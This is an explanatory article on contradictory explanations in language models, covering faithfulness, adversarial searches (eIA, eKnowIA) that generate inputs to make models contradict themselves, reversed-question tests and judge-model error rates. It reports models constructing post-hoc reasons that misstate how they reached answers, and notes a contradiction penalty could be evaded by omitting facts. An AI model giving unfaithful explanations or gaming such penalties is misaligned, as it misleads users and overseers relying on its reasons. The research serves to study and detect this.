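# Detecting and penalising contradictory explanations in language model training

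## What an inconsistent explanation is and what it can reveal

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give reasons for their answers, known as explanations or rationales. Some explanations follow the answer. When the model writes out its reasoning first, researchers call that reasoning a chain of thought. A model's explanations are not always consistent. For example, a model may say that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, and then say that penguins cannot. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* to introduce a method for training models to give more consistent explanations.

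Both of the model's answers are right, but its explanation is faulty, and a reader who believed it would expect the wrong answer about penguins. Other contradictions have other causes, and several of these look identical in the model's output. This matters when filtering contradictions out of training data or penalising a model for them, because both methods respond to the contradiction rather than its cause.

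### Four kinds of contradiction

A contradiction, or inconsistency, is either a pair of outputs from one model that cannot both be right or an explanation that does not fit the model's answer or behaviour. A model is consistent if it shows no such conflicts on the inputs tested. Four kinds of inconsistency recur in the research.

Explanations for related inputs can conflict with each other. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) built an automated attack that searches for such conflicts, and ran it on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Given a sentence about a man snowboarding in midair, the model accepted "A guy is outside in the snow" because "Snowboarding is done outside", and rejected "The guy is outside" because "Snowboarding is not done outside". These two explanations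 contradict each other whatever the input. Other pairs conflict only when they share a context. For example, "there is a dog in the image" and "there is no dog in the image" are incompatible only if they describe the same image.

An explanation can also conflict with the answer it accompanies. *CORA* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, counts an explanation as inconsistent if its reasoning implies a different answer from the one given or supplies no real evidence for that answer. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) distinguishes three cases. In a reversal, the answer goes against the reasoning's conclusion. In abandonment, the answer ignores considerations that the reasoning raised. In the third case, the reasoning is too thin to have produced so specific an answer. A single-letter answer after a page of reasoning is still consistent if it follows from that reasoning.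 Some conflicts are simple mistakes. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes models that are asked how A relates to B, work out how B relates to A, and then give that result without inverting it.

In the penguin case, an explanation conflicts with the model's behaviour on another input, so no second explanation is needed to show the inconsistency. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports a less artificial example from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The pork-belly question is a counterfactual input, a copy of the original with a controlled change,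 used to see how that change affects the answer.

Finally, a model can contradict itself on one unchanged input, simply because somebody ran it twice.

*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) also counts a mismatch between a model's internal reasoning and the explanation it outputs as inconsistency. This mismatch is a real failure, but it needs a separate name because nobody can detect it by comparing two texts.

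### Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness

The missing property is usually called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Accuracy is whether the answer is correct. A consistent model can still lack any of these three properties.

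Removing a contradiction does not necessarily make a model's explanations more accurate. The model could resolve the penguin contradiction by no longer claiming that all birds fly, or by claiming that penguins do. Chen, Singh and colleagues illustrate their training data with the line "all birds can fly so penguins can fly", which is consistent with the explanation about sparrows but false.

Consistent explanations can still be implausible. A lending model might reject every applicant whose surname has an odd number of letters, and give that as its reason each time. Its explanations would never conflict with one another or with its decisions, but they would not persuade anybody. Definitions of plausibility differ slightly: the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats it as persuasiveness regardless of correctness, while Chen, Zhong and colleagues allow factual correctness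 to count in the reader's judgement. There is a little experimental evidence that consistency and plausibility change independently. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports training models so that the parts of the input that drive the answer also drive the explanation. Three annotators then rated 80 explanations for plausibility on a three-point scale, and the average went from 2.92 before training to 2.88 after. Because the scores were already near the maximum and could hardly rise, the result mainly indicates that the training did not make the explanations noticeably less plausible.

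If the lending model decides by postcode but always cites income, its explanations are unfaithful. They will still all be consistent with its decisions if the applicants in the test set with good postcodes also have high incomes. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) makes this argument more generally. It reviews the published tests of faithfulness and concludes that they measure whether a model's outputs agree, not how the model works internally. A model that has learned to imitate both human answers and human explanations might compute the two quite differently, and agreement between the outputs would not reveal this.

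Some writers on hallucination use "faithfulness" to mean fidelity to the user's input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers confuse this with fidelity to the model's own reasoning, which is the sense that matters for contradictory explanations. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so all explanations will fail a strict test. They want to know when an explanation is faithful enough to use. In their worst case, a judge reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasons.

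### What a contradiction is evidence of

According to Camburu and colleagues, when a model gives two inconsistent explanations, either at least one of them does not faithfully describe how the model decided, or the model decided in a faulty way on at least one of the inputs. The pair alone does not show which fault is present. Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), adds that both may be present together.

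In their example, a model answers two questions about the same image. Asked "Is there an animal in the image?", it answers yes, because there is a dog in the image. Asked "Can you see a Husky in the image?", it answers no, because there is no dog in the image. One of the explanations may be made up, but both could be faithful. If the image does contain a dog, and the model detects it while processing the first question but misses it while processing the second, then each explanation accurately reports what the model found, and the defect is in its image recognition.

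The same two sentences could also come from the opposite fault, in which the model reasons correctly but misreports its reasoning. If the dog is a Labrador, the model may have detected it both times and correctly concluded that it was not a Husky. "No" is then the right answer for a good reason, but "there is no dog" is not that reason. The text alone does not distinguish this model from the one that missed the dog.

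Parcalabescu and Frank claim that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, though not sufficient. The version of the example where the model misses the dog casts some doubt on this, because each explanation is faithful and the pair is inconsistent. The claim holds only if the model's reasoning is stable from one input to the next. Jacovi and Goldberg list a premise of this kind among the assumptions behind existing tests: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. This premise justifies a finding of unfaithfulness when the inputs and outputs are alike but the explanations differ. In the dog example the answers differ too, so that finding does not follow.

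The same ambiguity appears in much stronger models. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 frontier models and one pretrained baseline on 4,834 pairs of reversed comparisons. One pair asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat lies south of the river. The model answered the first question by comparing hemispheres and correctly said no. It often said no to the reversed question too, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The researchers think such models are biased towards yes or no on certain question templates and then construct reasons to fit. They also consider that, as in the dog example, a change of wording may change which facts the model retrieves, in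 which case each chain of thought could be an accurate record of the model's reasoning. They favour the first explanation, partly because the bias is systematic and partly because probes of the model's internal state could partly detect it before the reasoning began, but they do not claim to have settled the direction of causation.

### Contradictions from chance

Camburu's diagnosis assumes that a model makes one decision per input for its explanation to be faithful to, but a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software ordinarily draws one at random, with a "temperature" setting that controls how likely it is to pick less probable tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) demonstrates that the same model and prompt yield different tokens on successive calls because the random-number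 generator has moved on, and that resetting the generator brings back the original sequence. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), some variation remains even at temperature zero, when the random draw is switched off.

A model's answers can vary considerably between runs. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports three samples at a moderate temperature for each of 60 problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave the same answer all three times on 75% of a set of mathematics problems, and a small DeepSeek reasoning model did so on 93% of a different set. This variation can also make explanations conflict. Suppose a model detects the dog in a picture in 70% of its runs, whatever the question. Two independent runs will then disagree about the dog 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). This could be called faulty decision-making, since the model should detect the dog every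 time, but it is a different fault from a systematic bias, and one conflicting pair of explanations is not enough to tell the two apart.

Repeated sampling can, to a fair extent, separate bias from chance. Arcuschin and colleagues sampled each question ten times and flagged a pair only when the two versions differed in accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no, and the errors ran in the direction of that lean. Chance alone would produce errors in both directions. When they drew 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates of flagged pairs, an average of 76% of those pairs still qualified. The salt-flat example shows both bias and chance. Across 200 runs of each question, Gemini answered no 198 times to the original and 126 times to the reverse, so in more than a third of runs on the reversed question its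 response differed from its usual answer.

Explanations may also be inconsistent because the model has no stable rule for choosing between answers. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) raises this possibility for explanations of the form "the answer would change if this fact were different". If the model's dividing line between one answer and the other shifts with the wording of the prompt, it is unclear what would make such an explanation correct.

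### Three things to trust

People who ask whether they can trust an inconsistent model may be asking whether its answer is correct, whether they can predict what it will do next, or whether its explanation accurately reports what caused the answer. A contradiction may give reason to doubt one of these but not the others.

GPT-4's explanation about the BLT was coherent, its background facts were correct, and the answer matched the dataset's label, but the explanation failed as a basis for predicting the model's other answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues measured how well explanations support such predictions using precision, the share of counterfactual questions on which the answer people infer from the explanation matches the model's actual answer. They found that precision was about 80% on tasks with two possible answers and did not correlate with plausibility, so readers cannot judge how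 well an explanation predicts the model's answers by how good it sounds.

More recent models give a better picture, with a catch. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals. Other language models predicted the answer to each counterfactual, once without the explanation of the original answer and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

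gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were followed by all five predictors getting the counterfactual wrong, and the researchers call these highly misleading. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. Each model answered each input only once, so some of the highly misleading cases may be due to the kind of chance just described.

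Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation's faithfulness by how well it predicts the model's behaviour. This is defensible because prediction can be measured, but it doesn't distinguish predicting a decision from reporting its cause. The lender that decides by postcode but cites income gives explanations that predict its decisions well as long as income and postcode go together, even though they misstate the cause. Conversely, Chen, Zhong and colleagues note that a printout of the model's raw weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a person trying to predict what the model will do.

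An explanation can help users judge when to trust an answer even if it misrepresents how the system reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its decision, but actually picks random meaningful words when the decision is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to rely on the system, even though every highlight would be false as an explanation of its decision.

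### How training enters

The proposed remedies all train the model further, in one of three ways. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on chosen examples, adjusting its weights to make the example outputs more probable. Preference optimisation uses pairs of outputs and trains the model to favour the better one in each pair; the best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Consistency training is any use of these techniques that favours outputs that agree with each other.

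*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that image-and-text models contradicted their own chains of thought more often after a common form of reinforcement learning. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not directly train the model to make its reasoning match that answer. A penalty for contradiction does, but it also depends only on the model's outputs. In the dog example, a model could avoid the penalty by reporting the dog in response to both questions, or by leaving dogs out of its explanations.

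## How contradictions are detected

Contradictions are hard to find by reading. An automated search found hundreds in the explanations generated by Camburu and colleagues' model, but the researchers found none when they read its explanations for the first 50 items of the test set. They also found none in explanations that mentioned women (a sample of 20) or snowboarding (all 16), which they chose because the search had already found contradictions on those subjects. The model's explanations were consistent even for inputs that other researchers had written to confuse it. For example, one explanation was that not all birds are swans, and the explanation for the reversed case was that a swan is a bird.

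The search succeeded because it could generate new inputs, while the readers had only the ones in the test set. A detector must therefore find a second input on which the model may contradict itself, and then decide whether it has. Methods do these two tasks differently and make different kinds of mistakes.

### Searching with rules

The search by Camburu and colleagues, now known as eIA (explanation inconsistency attack), works backwards from the contradiction. Its target was the model that judges whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The attack keeps the premise fixed and looks for a new hypothesis that will make the model contradict its earlier explanation:

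1. Train a second model to run in reverse, so that it takes a premise and an explanation and produces a hypothesis. On test items this reverse model recovered the exact original hypothesis 33% of the time.
2. Take one of the target model's explanations and write a list of statements that contradict it.
3. Give each statement to the reverse model, along with the premise, to get a hypothesis that might lead the target model to make that statement.
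4. Give the target model the premise and the new hypothesis, and record its explanation.
5. Count a contradiction if this explanation matches a statement on the list word for word.

Simple rules produce the list in step 2. One deletes "not" from the explanation. Another moves the explanation's words into a different template. Explanations in this dataset follow a few templates, such as "X is a type of Y" when the hypothesis follows from the premise and "X is not Y" when the hypothesis contradicts it. Switching between these two turns "Dog is a type of animal" into "dog is not animal". The poor grammar does little harm because the reverse model has learned to write normal hypotheses.

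The attack found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test items. Many of these repeated the same two explanations with a different hypothesis, which left 540 distinct pairs. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and judged the hypothesis realistic in 82. Most of the other hypotheses repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." Scaling the 540 pairs down by this proportion gives about 443, a success rate of roughly 4.5%.

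The attack searched for inputs that would provoke contradictions, so this rate does not show how often an ordinary user would encounter them. It probably also misses many contradictions, since an explanation that contradicts the first in different words will not match anything on the list. The target model was also unusual because a separate network chose its answer from the explanation alone, so a contradictory explanation usually came with a different answer.

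*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) introduced a faster successor called eKnowIA. The older attack needed about ten handwritten templates for each possible answer, and new ones for each new dataset. eKnowIA changes only step 2, where it uses three general rules. It adds or removes a negation, replaces an adjective or adverb with its antonym, or replaces the last noun with an unrelated one, such as "plant" for "human". The antonyms and unrelated nouns come from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday relations between words.

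Word swaps do not always produce contradictions. Jang and colleagues had to filter out pairs such as "A dog is not a car" and "A dog is not a bike". After reading 3,000 detections, they also discarded some bad database entries, including one that treated "flower" and "plant" as distinct. Some doubtful cases remained, such as a published example that pairs "a stove heats the room" with "a stove heats the outside", which could both be true.

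They measured the attack in two ways:

success rate = test items with at least one detected contradiction ÷ all test items

hit rate = detected contradictions ÷ contradictory statements tried

On the premise-and-hypothesis data, eKnowIA had a success rate of 12.88% and took 40 minutes when run against WT5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The older attack, eIA, had a success rate of 2.19% and took ten days. eKnowIA was faster because it tried far fewer statements per contradiction, finding 1,494 contradictions with 88,000 statements, while eIA found 384 with 24 million. On a set of commonsense questions, the two attacks had success rates of only 0.95% and 0.32%. The contradiction rate measured for WT5-base on the premise-and-hypothesis data was nearly six times higher with eKnowIA than with eIA, so a reported rate depends on the detector as well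 as the model.

Jang and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation justified its answer, and found that better-rated explanations did not necessarily mean fewer contradictions. On the commonsense questions, WT5-base's explanations were rated higher than those of a model called CAGE (0.55 against 0.43 out of 1), but the attack succeeded more often on WT5-base (0.95% of items against 0.42%), though these percentages represent only a handful of contradictions. On the premise-and-hypothesis data, a model called NILE had better-rated explanations than WT5-base (0.80 against 0.76) and the attack succeeded on it much less often (3.13% against 12.88%). With one comparison in each direction, the study does not show that ratings and consistency are unrelated. Jang and colleagues also tested adding relevant ConceptNet facts to the model's input as a remedy.

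Both attacks are now mainly of historical interest. They suit one-sentence explanations that follow a pattern, but a current model may write a page of reasoning that will never match a prepared statement word for word. Camburu and colleagues suggested training a model to recognise contradictory pairs instead of matching text. Recent detectors take a similar approach, using language models to write the second input, compare the outputs, or both.

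### Predicting the model's next answer

Chen, Zhong and colleagues got their 80% precision figure for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from a test called counterfactual simulatability. In this test, a reader uses a model's explanation to work out how the model should answer a related question.

Language models wrote ten related questions for each explanation in a set of yes-or-no questions. Three people then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each related question. It did for about 59% of them, and the researchers calculated precision on only those.

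A second measure, generality, is low when an explanation implies answers only to near copies of the original question. It is one minus the average similarity between the remaining questions. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to a wider range of questions. Generality and precision were uncorrelated.

Readers sometimes disagree about what an explanation implies. For example, they disagreed about whether an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans implied an answer to whether turtles outlive sharks. Chen, Zhong and colleagues reduced the disagreement by asking readers to judge strict logical implication, using their own common sense only for what the explanation didn't cover. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers should expect it to answer that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores.

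Under this rule, a model that has wrongly learned that pigs are not omnivores will answer no, and the measure will count that answer as a failure even though it is consistent with the model's explanation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues accept this because testing a model's knowledge before every question would take too long. Low precision can therefore come from gaps in the model's knowledge as well as from misleading explanations. The two are equally bad for someone who only wants to predict the model, but the difference matters when deciding what to penalise.

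To check that the measure could recognise a bad explanation, the researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and forced it to explain the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%. They also tested whether GPT-4 could replace human readers, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.50). On a second task, choosing the better of two replies, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.30 against 0.27). But people agreed so little on this task that matching them is weak evidence that GPT-4 could replace them.

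On the yes-or-no questions, a chain of thought predicted the model's behaviour no better than an explanation written after the answer, even though the model produces its answer with the chain of thought already in its context. GPT-4's precision was 81% with a chain of thought and 84% with an explanation written afterwards. GPT-3.5's was 77% with both.

Precision alone does not show how much an explanation helped, because a reader who expects a good model to answer easy questions correctly will often predict its answers well without reading any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase design to test whether explanations improve the predictions of people and of language models. The gain formula of Mayne and colleagues also corrects for what readers can predict without an explanation. Other tests check whether an explanation mentions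 the features that influenced the answer.

### Asking the question in reverse

Detecting contradictory answers to a comparison and its reverse requires no interpretation. Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 question pairs from 29 sets of facts, such as release dates, book lengths and the locations of lakes. They chose items whose values differed by 5% to 25% of the full range, so that the comparisons were neither trivial nor ambiguous.

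The judge model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the simple task of reading each chain of thought and recording whether it ended in yes, no or neither. On 300 responses it agreed with a human almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.994), and a stronger model gave the same verdict 99.3% of the time. The researchers then counted the pairs that met their criteria for systematic bias:

| Model | Developer | Pairs flagged |
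|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 6.54% |
| QwQ 32B | Alibaba | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | Meta | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Meta | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Anthropic | 0.45% |
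| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | OpenAI | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | Anthropic | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | Anthropic | 0.04% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the table is more useful for understanding the method than for judging current systems. The results were fairly stable. For example, GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% when the sampling temperature was changed.

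The hard part is making sure that the two questions are opposites. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to remove ambiguous questions and improved this filter over five rounds of checking by hand. Rates of apparent contradiction across models fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, so faulty questions had accounted for many of the apparent contradictions. The final filter tends to remove too many questions rather than too few. In a test on new questions, it removed 45 of the 56 that a human considered ambiguous, but also 73 that the human considered clear.

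About 2% of the pairs in the final dataset are still ambiguous. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that this is too few to explain the highest rates in the table. But the models at the bottom have rates below 2%, so ambiguous questions could in principle account for all their flagged pairs, although a model will not necessarily give biased answers to an ambiguous pair.

A model can also avoid contradicting itself by not answering, so a low contradiction rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model declined to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of all, with only two flagged pairs, when it could use up to 1,024 tokens for thinking. But on 27% of the questions, at least one of its ten responses gave no clear answer. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, that figure fell to 6.5% and the share of flagged pairs rose to 0.25%. In about 80% of those pairs, the version with the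 shorter limit had failed to give a clear answer at least once. In a separate experiment, the researchers told five models that they could reply "N/A". Claude 3.5 Haiku's contradiction rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76% and ChatGPT-4o's from 0.49% to 0.06%, but GPT-4o-mini's barely changed and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly.

Reversed questions catch contradictions between answers, and the explanations are examined only afterwards. Arcuschin and colleagues had a judge model classify how the explanations in flagged pairs differed, and compared its results with human labels on 227 pairs. The judge was good at spotting changed facts, such as two release dates for the same film. It found 96% of these cases, and 79% of its reports were correct. It was poor at spotting a switch of argument, like the one in Gemini's answers about the salt flat. It found 59% of these cases, and only 32% of its reports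 were correct. It tended to mistake new wording for a new argument and to overlook real changes in the standard that the model applied. A penalty on explanations depends on detecting these switches of argument, which is the harder task.

### Judge models and false alarms

Most pairs of explanations do not come from questions with a fixed logical relationship, so the detector has to compare the texts themselves. It can use a small natural language inference (NLI) classifier, trained on the same premise-and-hypothesis task as Camburu's model, or prompt a large language model to check whether the texts contradict each other.

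*LegalWiz* (2025) compared an NLI model with a large language model on contradictions within legal documents. The NLI model found 82% of the contradictions, but only 37% of the passages it flagged were real contradictions. The large language model found 76%, and about 74% of the passages it flagged were real. Combining the two models worked better than using either alone, with an F1 score of 89.5% (F1 combines both measures in one number). These figures probably overstate the accuracy of all three detectors, because the researchers tested them only on passages that the detectors had flagged and on contradictions planted for the test. A natural contradiction that every detector missed would not count against any of them.

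Contradictions are also likely to be much rarer in training data than in a test set built to contain them, and this changes what a flag is worth. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 pairs of explanations are contradictory, and that a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the consistent pairs. It will flag 18 of the 20 real contradictions and 49 of the 980 consistent pairs. If training penalises every flagged pair, only 18 of the 67 penalties, or about 27%, are deserved. In general:

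share of penalties deserved = (r × c) ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the proportion of pairs that are contradictory, c is the proportion of contradictions that the judge catches, and f is the proportion of consistent pairs that it wrongly flags.

Catching more contradictions would barely raise the share of penalties that are deserved. A judge that caught all 20 would raise it only to 29%, whereas one that cut its false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%. The share also falls as training succeeds. If the model learns to contradict itself half as often and the judge stays the same, only about 15% of the penalties will be deserved. Undeserved penalties mostly add noise if the judge's errors are random, but a judge that regularly mistakes new wording for a new argument will train the model to repeat its wording.

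Measured results can be worse than this invented example. Arcuschin and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check its own correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, for clearly illogical steps. Stricter automatic checks, followed by human review, had identified 21 such steps out of 1,261. Claude flagged 17 of them and 88 others, so 16% of its flags were correct. In solutions that Claude had written with extended thinking, the same process had identified 10 illogical steps out of 3,726. Claude flagged 6 of them and 137 others, so 4% of its flags were correct. Some of the other steps it flagged may also have been illogical, because people reviewed only the steps that the stricter checks had picked out.

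A second judge could confirm each flag. If it had the same error rates as the first judge in the invented example, and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, about 16 real contradictions and 2 or 3 false alarms would remain, so 87% of the penalties would be deserved.

Actual judges may not combine so neatly. *Privacy Washing* (2026), a study of contradictions in companies' privacy policies, describes a pilot in which an NLI model flagged 71 pairs of passages and a panel of three large language models confirmed only 14 of them. A human reviewer had judged 45 of the 71 genuine, so the panel must have rejected at least 31 pairs that the reviewer accepted, including all nine from Tesla's policy. The panel confirmed 126 pairs in total, but the NLI model had scored 112 of those too low to flag, many at exactly zero. Requiring both to agree would have kept only 14 of the 183 pairs that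 at least one of them picked out.

The pilot used a single reviewer, who may have been too generous, and an early version of the system that the researchers later replaced. Legal prose also differs greatly from a chatbot's explanations. Still, *Privacy Washing* concludes that the panel's verdicts cannot be treated as ground truth, and that experts need to check them before anyone claims to know how accurate the detector is.

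## How well contradictions predict wrong answers

Even a perfect detector shows only that a model has contradicted itself. How much this should lower a reader's trust in an answer depends on how often contradictions accompany wrong answers compared with right ones.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A check finds contradictions in 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, so it flags 80 of each. Half of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 120 of the 840 unflagged answers, or 14.3%. A user who rejects every flagged answer raises the accuracy of the accepted answers from 80% to 85.7%, but loses 80 right answers and still accepts 120 of the 200 wrong ones.

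As with the judge's false alarms, a flag is weaker evidence of a wrong answer when wrong answers are rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, about 92% of the answers flagged by the same check would be right.

Researchers often summarise a check by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1. The check in the example scores 0.65.

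Some contradictions guarantee an error. If a model answers yes to both a comparison and its exact reverse, one of the answers must be wrong. But explanations can contradict each other even when both answers are right, as in the penguin example. Chen, Singh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.099 between consistency and accuracy in their study of explanations.

### Forecasts that do not add up

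Consistency would be especially useful as a substitute for accuracy when evaluating forecasts, because nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the probabilities of related events and tested whether those probabilities were consistent with each other.

If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, someone betting at those odds could guarantee a profit. The researchers used the size of that profit to measure inconsistency. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

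The table lists the ten rules tested, where P(A) is the probability the model assigns to event A. The last two columns show how strongly breaking each rule was associated with a worse Brier score. One set of 242 questions came from forecasting websites, and a language model wrote the other set of 1,000 from news articles.

| Check | Rule | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
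|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
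| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rules predicted accuracy best. Negation, perhaps the most obvious rule, predicted it moderately well on one set of questions but correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction on the other. A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random noise in the forecasts, gave higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

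These correlations were calculated from at most 15 forecasters, built from eight models with and without a chain of thought. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the relationship. For comparison, the models' error rates on college-level exam questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

The correlations also compare different forecasters, not individual forecasts from one model. They could help someone choose which model to ask, but they do not show that a model's inconsistent forecasts are less accurate than its consistent ones.

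The researchers then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by forcing it to be consistent. Their program asks the model a question and one or more related questions, then adjusts the probabilities until they obey a chosen rule, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. If the model gives an event 90% and its opposite 40%, the second figure implies 60% for the event. The program changes the forecasts to a value between the two, about 79% for the event, and 21% for its opposite. It can repeat the process on its own corrected forecasts.

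On the news questions, four rounds of enforcing the negation rule reduced GPT-4o-mini's failure rate on that rule from 43% to 9%. But its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201, and its average violation of the conditional rule roughly doubled. Enforcing the paraphrase rule instead improved the Brier score to 0.175, and enforcing the expected evidence rule improved it to 0.173, but enforcing negation and paraphrase together worsened it to 0.202. Paleka and colleagues conclude that greater consistency did not reliably improve accuracy.

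These mixed results are unsurprising, because the program has no information about which of the conflicting forecasts is closer to the truth. If the event in the example happens, moving the forecast from 90% to 79% has made it worse. A model could also satisfy the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules by answering 50% to everything, but its Brier score would be worse than that of any of the corrected forecasters.

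### Disagreement between repeated answers

A simpler check is to ask the same question several times. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes sampling 200 answers to each question and calculating their entropy, a measure of how varied they are. Entropy was somewhat useful for predicting errors, but larger models often wrote many different correct programs for the same coding problem, so varied answers were not a reliable sign that a model did not know what to do.

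Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed part of this problem by comparing meanings instead of wording. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. The main experiments used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by an NLI classifier or a large language model.
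3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and scale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

where p is the probability of each group. If ten equally probable answers all mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is 0.33, and if they split five to five, it is 0.69 (using natural logarithms).

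In one example, Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, and it sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call arbitrary errors of this kind confabulations. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy based on exact wording scored 0.691, and a method that asks the model whether its answer is true scored 0.698.

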